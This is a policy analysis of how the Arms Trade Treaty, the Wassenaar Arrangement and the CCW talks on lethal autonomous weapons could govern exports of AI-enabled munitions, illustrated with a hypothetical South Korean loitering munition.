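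As a related safeguard, the December draft said that states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. But it did not specify whether the exporter or the buyer should review an update that the exporter supplies.

### Wassenaar's reports and refusal notices

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no equivalent of Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty. Under its founding document, the Initial Elements, each member is solely responsible for its decision to approve or refuse a transfer, and members mostly commit to sharing information with one another.

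Every six months, Wassenaar members report their deliveries of major conventional arms to non-members, in categories based on the UN Register. A report gives the recipient and the quantity, and usually the model and type, although these details are not required for missiles. If South Korea delivered a loitering munition that selects its own targets and reported it as a missile, the other members would learn how many it had delivered and to whom, but they might not learn of this capability. If the buyer were a member, as Ukraine is, South Korea would not have to report the delivery.

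The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules on refusals apply to dual-use items. If Seoul refused to license a thermal camera for the buyer's own drone programme, for reasons relevant to the arrangement's aims, it would notify the other members. For the more sensitive items, members are supposed to do this within 60 days. Another member could still approve an essentially identical sale, but if it did so within three years of the refusal, it would have to notify the rest, again within 60 days for the more sensitive items. Members kept the freedom to approve such sales because they disagree about which buyers are dangerous, and a binding refusal would give each of them a veto over the others' exports.

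Seoul would not have to announce a refusal to export the munition itself, so a Turkish competitor could take the order without knowing that South Korea had turned it down. By contrast, EU members consult one another about refused arms licences and record the refusals in a confidential database, although each still makes its own decision.

The checks also differ in purpose. Wassenaar's central aim is to prevent destabilising accumulations of arms, so its members focus on quantity and regional balance. An order for 20,000 munitions could alarm the buyer's neighbours even if its forces complied fully with IHL. An order for 50 would hardly change the military balance, but the buyer could still use them against ambulances. That risk is a clear problem under Article 7 of the ATT but has little bearing on Wassenaar's central aim. Wassenaar's voluntary guidelines on small arms and light weapons do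 ask members to consider human rights and the laws of war, but they cover few of the larger weapons in which autonomy matters most.

### The CCW's missing transfer clause

Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any LAWS that nobody could use in line with international humanitarian law. The draft allowed states to keep, acquire or transfer such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures. They could have only the minimum quantity necessary and would have to destroy the weapons when they no longer needed them. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a similar exception for mines used in clearance training, but the draft did not specify what the training should be for.

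The chair almost certainly removed the transfer clause before the group adopted its report. On 3 September 2026, the day before the adoption, he told delegates that he had removed "the former para 34", according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's working paper places the draft's prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, in an order that matches the December text, where the transfer clause was the fourth prohibition. Austria's delegate regretted the removal of a paragraph on "manufacturing and other issues", and Armenia's delegate wished that the revised text had addressed transfers and diversion.

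None of these statements establishes what happened in the final hours, so the transfer clause could have been restored on 4 September, but this is unlikely. Austria complained the following week that important paragraphs had gone, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not mention a transfer clause among the strengths of the adopted text.

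The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and said it could return in future negotiations on an instrument. Belgium and Brazil also regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected later work to resolve the issue.

Even if the CCW clause returned as binding law, it would not stop the sale in the example. The test under the clause is whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. A munition that reliably recognises tanks passes, because a buyer could lawfully use it against an armoured column in open country. It would still pass if the buyer planned to launch it into a crowded town, because the fault would lie in the buyer's conduct, not in the weapon. Article 7 of the ATT does require the exporting state to assess the buyer's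 likely conduct. The CCW clause would mainly affect weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as one that attacked anything warm in a city. States could not supply such a weapon, even if nobody had yet fired one.

Human Rights Watch also notes that the final text has no references to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A licensing officer would want evidence on all of these, and the deletions make it harder to present them as an agreed international standard. The text does keep a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Turkey stated that the elements create no new legal obligations. Turkey is right about their legal effect, because the report only recommends the elements to the CCW parties. Officials in Seoul can therefore use the elements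 as questions to ask about a transfer, but the elements do not oblige them to refuse it.

### Compliance with the ATT in practice

ATT parties must report their arms exports and imports each year. About ten months after the deadline, they had filed 68 per cent of the reports due for 2024, up from 63 per cent for 2022, according to Control Arms' summary of the treaty's reporting group. States withheld 31 per cent of reports from the public. If that share applies to the 2024 reports, fewer than half of those due were public.

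Better reporting would help, but it would reveal little about how well states make these decisions. A party reports the arms it approved or delivered, without explaining how it judged the risk. If South Korea reported 500 missiles sold to the buyer, nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had seen the test results for the targeting software.

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. In May 2025, Amnesty International reported that the paramilitaries had Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers, which the United Arab Emirates had almost certainly re-exported. The UAE denies arming the group. China is a party to the ATT, while the UAE has signed but not ratified it. Article 11 requires an exporting party to assess the risk of such diversion, so China had to consider whether the UAE might pass the weapons on, as well as how the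 UAE's own forces would use them.

Two organisations raised the war in Sudan at the ATT working group in 2026. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian human rights group, called for stricter risk assessments and compliance with the arms embargo, and Control Arms cited the war as a reason to reassess old licences. Delegations expressed concern but did not agree on any follow-up. A loitering munition could reach a third country in the same way, and the new user might have none of the training on which the original approval depended.

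National courts are another possible check, but a British case shows how weak that check can be. In September 2024 the UK government suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel after concluding there was a clear risk that Israel might use the equipment in serious violations of IHL in Gaza. It exempted F-35 fighter parts that went into a shared international supply chain, even though some could reach Israel. Ministers argued that cutting off the parts would disrupt the whole F-35 programme and harm international security.

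Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption, and the High Court in London dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. The judges held that ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters, had to decide whether Britain should stop supplying the programme. They also declined to decide whether the exemption breached Articles 6 and 7 of the ATT, because Parliament had not made the treaty part of domestic law. The case shows that a party can accept that there is a clear risk and continue the exports for strategic reasons without a court ruling on whether it met its treaty obligations.

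Dutch judges handled a similar case differently. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel because of the clear risk of serious IHL violations. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the government should make this assessment, but it ordered the government to reassess the licence within six weeks and kept the export ban in place in the meantime. An exporter's duty to reassess an existing licence can therefore affect exports in practice, but that depends heavily on whether national law lets a court enforce it.

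## Which forum suits the task, and how the three could work together

Governments and campaigners argue mostly about where to negotiate rules on the use of autonomous weapons. Few have asked which forum should control exports, so part of the case for each forum has to be inferred from their arguments about other matters.

### The case for the ATT

The case for the ATT is largely a reconstruction. Its conclusion is that the parties should extend the treaty to the short-range munitions, small armed boats and targeting software that it may now miss. Some governments lean towards this. In a survey reported in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Varisco, Maletta and Robin, 2021), some states wanted the treaty to match the Wassenaar and EU military lists, and some also thought that uncrewed vehicles and military AI had made its categories outdated. Only 35 states answered, most of them European.

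The ATT already governs transfers and requires its parties to run a licensing system and assess risks, so in principle a rule on autonomous weapons would need no new institutions. However, 12 of the 64 initial reports that parties had made public by October 2021 stated that the country had no control list. Adding a category to the treaty would change little in such countries, because officials would have no list to add it to.

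The Arms Trade Treaty binds its parties, while Wassenaar's commitments are not binding. But the treaty does not bind the United States or Russia, and Varisco and colleagues also count Saudi Arabia, India and Egypt among the large importers outside it. The missing exporters are a bigger problem than the missing importers, because South Korea, as a party, must assess a sale to India even though India is not one, while the treaty does not require Russia to assess its sales.

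The last premise, that the parties can amend the treaty by vote and so no single state can block a change, is correct, but Article 20 makes the process slow. Parties could first propose amendments in December 2020, six years after the treaty entered into force, and their conference may consider them only every three years. If the three years run from the 2021 conference, the next opportunity is in 2027.

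The ATT Secretariat must circulate a proposal at least 180 days before that conference. A majority of the parties must then say within 120 days that they want to consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus at the conference. If they can't, they can adopt the amendment as a last resort by three-quarters of those voting for or against. It enters into force 90 days after a majority of the parties have accepted it, and only for the states that accept.

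The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 parties, so 60 would have to support considering an amendment. If all 118 then voted, 89 would have to vote in favour, so 30 could defeat it. China could lose the vote, decline to accept the amendment and go on exporting short-range loitering munitions under the old text. If South Korea accepted the amendment, it would have to assess sales that its Chinese competitors could make without an assessment.

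Amending the list of weapons in Article 2(1) would also affect the articles on imports, transit, brokering, diversion, record-keeping and reporting, which all refer to that list, so small administrations would take on several new duties at once. Nobody had formally proposed an amendment by late 2021, and the parties have adopted none since. During the original negotiations, states discussed matching the Wassenaar and EU lists but rejected the idea. A three-quarters majority in 2027 is unlikely because the parties were still divided in 2026 over whether to discuss new technology at all.

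### The case for Wassenaar

The argument for Wassenaar, also partly a reconstruction, is that its members should write the controls because they already have detailed technical lists and include many of the most advanced suppliers.

The Wassenaar control lists are useful because a licensing officer can check a product against them, but autonomy is harder to specify than range or wavelength. The members tried something similar in 2013, when they added controls related to "intrusion software" and defined it by what it does to a computer. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools for defending networks, and the members narrowed it in 2017. An entry for software that selects targets could also cover systems that shoot down incoming missiles, so it would probably need several rounds of revision.

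The revisions would need consensus, so Russia could veto them and leave the other members to set controls on their own. An exporter may then need a licence for a product that its competitors abroad can export without one. Still, SIPRI saw no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes, and took this as a sign that many states value them.

Wassenaar covers the advanced suppliers of drones less well than those of sensors, because China, Israel and Iran are all outside it. China has its own export controls, and since September 2023 it has required licences for some drones and drone parts. But it doesn't receive the notices Wassenaar members share when they refuse an export, and it has no say in what goes on the common control lists.

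A more political objection is that a club of suppliers writes rules for everyone else. Lustgarten (2015), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, calls the membership "very US- and Euro-centric" and notes the absence of newer exporters such as China and Brazil. India has since joined, but China and Brazil have not. In 2021, despite Western opposition, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries.

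Wassenaar's defenders can reply that other states choose to use its lists. Varisco and colleagues found that non-members such as Georgia and Serbia referred to the Wassenaar or EU lists in their ATT reports, and that New Zealand had based a simpler model list for Pacific island states on the munitions list. This is a good answer for weapons but less convincing for dual-use items, because a hospital or farm that wants a thermal camera needs the supplier's licence even if its government never adopted the list.

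### The case for the CCW

Turkey argued for keeping the talks in the CCW at the expert group's final session in September 2026, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. It said discussions there were most productive "on the basis of consensus", and wanted any document to record areas where states agree. It also said the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

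Another reason some governments prefer the CCW is that China, India, Russia and the United States all belong to it. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) draws this reason from confidential interviews with diplomats from all UN regional groups. Many interviewees thought a rule would have little effect without support from the states most likely to develop and use these weapons, such as these four.

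However, states can take part in the talks and still reject the result. Israel joined the CCW but never accepted its protocol on incendiary weapons, and the military powers could do the same with a protocol on autonomous weapons. Some interviewees also objected to giving a few powerful states so much influence over IHL when their record of complying with it is poor.

The CCW's other advantage is that its text addresses use. An export ban needs a standard for deciding which weapons are unacceptable, and neither the ATT nor Wassenaar has one for autonomy. But the CCW group approaches the subject through IHL, and Blanchard and Goussac note that it has not addressed some issues states raised in New York, including human rights law and the proliferation of these weapons. Proliferation is the issue closest to export control, yet the group's final report probably has no clause on transfers.

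Diplomats also disagree about whether consensus makes an agreement more legitimate. Some told Blanchard and Goussac that a majority vote in the General Assembly can give a false impression of global agreement. Others replied that deadlock undermines the CCW's own legitimacy, and the outcome in November 2026 supports this second view. A government that wants producers to accept binding rules has reason to stay in the CCW only while a protocol remains possible. Turkey does not want a binding result, so its position does not depend on whether a protocol is possible.

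### Ways round a block

The CCW's own rules allow negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority (currently 65 of 128) agree, he must convene one, and states outside the CCW may take part.

Supporters of a treaty may have enough states behind them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, one more than necessary. Support has grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) compares its total of over 70, which includes some non-parties, with 42 a year earlier. An even larger number favoured a binding instrument halfway through the Review Conference, according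 to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

But these states did not promise to request a conference over Russian and American objections, and some may now prefer to give the new mandate a chance. Ignoring the Secretary-General's letter also has the same effect as refusing, because a majority of all the parties must agree.

Article 8 offers a reliable way to start negotiations, but even a successful request might not remove the veto. Under Article 8, the conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Blanchard and Goussac cite parallel wording elsewhere in Article 8 to explain the CCW's consensus rule. Treaty supporters could argue that a conference open to all states may set its own voting rules, but Russia would be present and could dispute that.

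The General Assembly could instead convene a conference that decides by vote. It did this in December 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and states adopted the text the following July. A treaty negotiated this way could cover proliferation and human rights as well as IHL, which would leave more room for export rules. The work need not take long. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the seven states that wanted a protocol by 2027 asked for only 25 days of negotiations. The obstacle is that many of the 163 states that supported the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons might not vote to move the talks out of the CCW.

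Willing states could also negotiate by themselves. Canada began such a process on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, after the CCW had produced only a weak protocol, and states signed a ban 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, after CCW parties failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the success of both treaties, and of the nuclear ban, to a shared purpose, voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. It recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. The main weakness of this approach is that opponents can stay away, although their absence makes a shared purpose easier to find.

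The expert group's timetable may delay all these routes. The interviewees in 2025 broadly agreed that states should not decide on a new direction before the group's mandate ended in 2026. The new mandate runs until 2028, and governments that do not want to choose can make the same argument for two more years. By contrast, Løvold concludes from the November conference that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

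### The ATT vote of 2013 as a test case

When the ATT negotiations failed to reach consensus, the General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote within days, which shows that a vote can get a treaty past a veto. Lustgarten lists China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Egypt and most of the Gulf monarchies among the states that abstained.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are in a weaker position than the ATT's supporters were in 2013. The ATT's supporters had a finished treaty to vote on, while the CCW group has produced only elements of an instrument. The United States and the large European exporters voted for the ATT, and Russia and China did not vote against it. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons.

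The ATT also shows the risk of making concessions to win a powerful state's support. Lustgarten writes that the United States was strong enough to have its "redlines" respected and that others had to compromise, particularly on ammunition. As a result, the treaty's rules on diversion and reporting do not cover ammunition. The United States stayed out anyway, and Lustgarten thinks there was never a serious chance that the Senate would approve the treaty. But China abstained in 2013 and joined in 2020, so a state that stays out at first may still join later.

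### What a treaty without the main producers achieves

The record on mines and cluster munitions is mixed. The open trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared for decades, but the mine ban does not explain all of that decline, because the United States, which never joined, had already stopped exporting them in 1992, before the ban. In November 2024 the United States approved anti-personnel mines for Ukraine, which was then a party to the ban, and it had been sending Ukraine cluster munitions since July 2023.

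Parties can also leave. Blanchard and Goussac note that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine cited security concerns when they announced their withdrawal from the mine ban, though Ukraine described its step as a suspension. These governments had accepted the ban for years and gave it up when they felt threatened by Russia. Autonomous drones are probably more useful to them than mines, so a ban on such drones would be under even more pressure.

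A treaty among willing states could still affect producers outside it if it covered parts. Austria, one of the strongest supporters of binding rules, is home to Rotax, whose engines powered Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone. Rotax's Canadian parent company suspended deliveries in 2020 after learning of this use. Turkey kept producing the drone, so losing a supplier of ordinary parts raises costs without necessarily stopping production, though a specialised sensor would be harder to replace.

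### A combined design

The three forums could divide the task of governing military AI transfers. No government has proposed the following design as a whole, but each part builds on an existing rule or proposal.

Suppose the South Korean company makes two versions of its 40-kilometre loitering munition. One attacks only tanks and radars, and the other also attacks soldiers on foot. Suppose also that the CCW parties adopt a protocol that bans autonomous weapons targeting people, as Stop Killer Robots wants, and forbids states to transfer them, and that South Korea accepts it.

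Article 6(2) of the ATT then forbids South Korea to authorise an export of the version that attacks soldiers, whoever the buyer is. The protocol alone would already make the sale unlawful, so the ATT mostly helps in practice, by connecting the ban to a licensing system that South Korea must maintain and enforce anyway. The protocol could also use the ATT's definition of a transfer, so that the ban covers brokering and transit. The version that attacks only tanks and radars would still go through the risk assessment in Article 7.

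The officials also need to know which version of the munition is being exported. South Korea's list already covers the munition, but exporters do not have to declare under a separate entry that the munition selects its own targets. Wassenaar members could add an entry for munitions with that capability and require exporters to declare which kinds of target the software can recognise. Officials could use the entry to identify which applications to check against the protocol, though it would not determine whether a weapon is lawful.

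Russia could veto both the protocol and the Wassenaar entry. If it did, like-minded states could still put the entry on their national lists. A treaty from the General Assembly or a group of willing states would work as well as a CCW protocol, because Article 6(2) of the Arms Trade Treaty applies to any international agreement that the exporter has joined, though fewer producers would probably join such a treaty.

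### Where the combination fails

Membership is the most obvious gap. If Seoul refused the sale, the buyer could turn to Turkey or Iran, which are outside the ATT and unlikely to accept the protocol. If China accepted the protocol, it could be bound by both that and Article 6(2), but it would write its own technical entries. It might therefore treat a munition that needs a special check in Seoul as an ordinary missile. The design works best for states that already have strict controls, and it could move some sales to states that do not.

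The protocol and the ATT also define weapons differently, so a backpack version with a range of 10 kilometres could fall under the protocol's ban but outside the ATT's missile category. South Korea would still have to obey the protocol, but the ATT's Article 6(2) would not apply unless South Korea chose to treat the munition as covered.

A munition whose human-confirmation step can be switched off counts as a LAWS on the CCW chair's reading. But if the Wassenaar entry covered only munitions "specially designed" for autonomous attack, its manufacturer could argue that it had designed this one for human control. Wassenaar members could avoid the dispute by copying the CCW's capability test into the entry, though the states drafting the CCW instrument can still change that test.

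Software is the hardest gap to close. The company could sell a version that cannot select targets, which the protocol would allow. The buyer's engineers could then download a public object-recognition model, retrain it on pictures of soldiers and install it. The finished weapon would break the protocol's ban, but no banned weapon would have crossed a border and nobody would have needed a licence for the public model. If the buyer had accepted the protocol, it would be responsible for the breach. Otherwise, only the general rules of IHL would limit its use of the weapon.

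Seoul could reduce this risk by licensing only munitions that run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. A capable buyer might still replace the onboard computer, but that takes more skill than loading a file.
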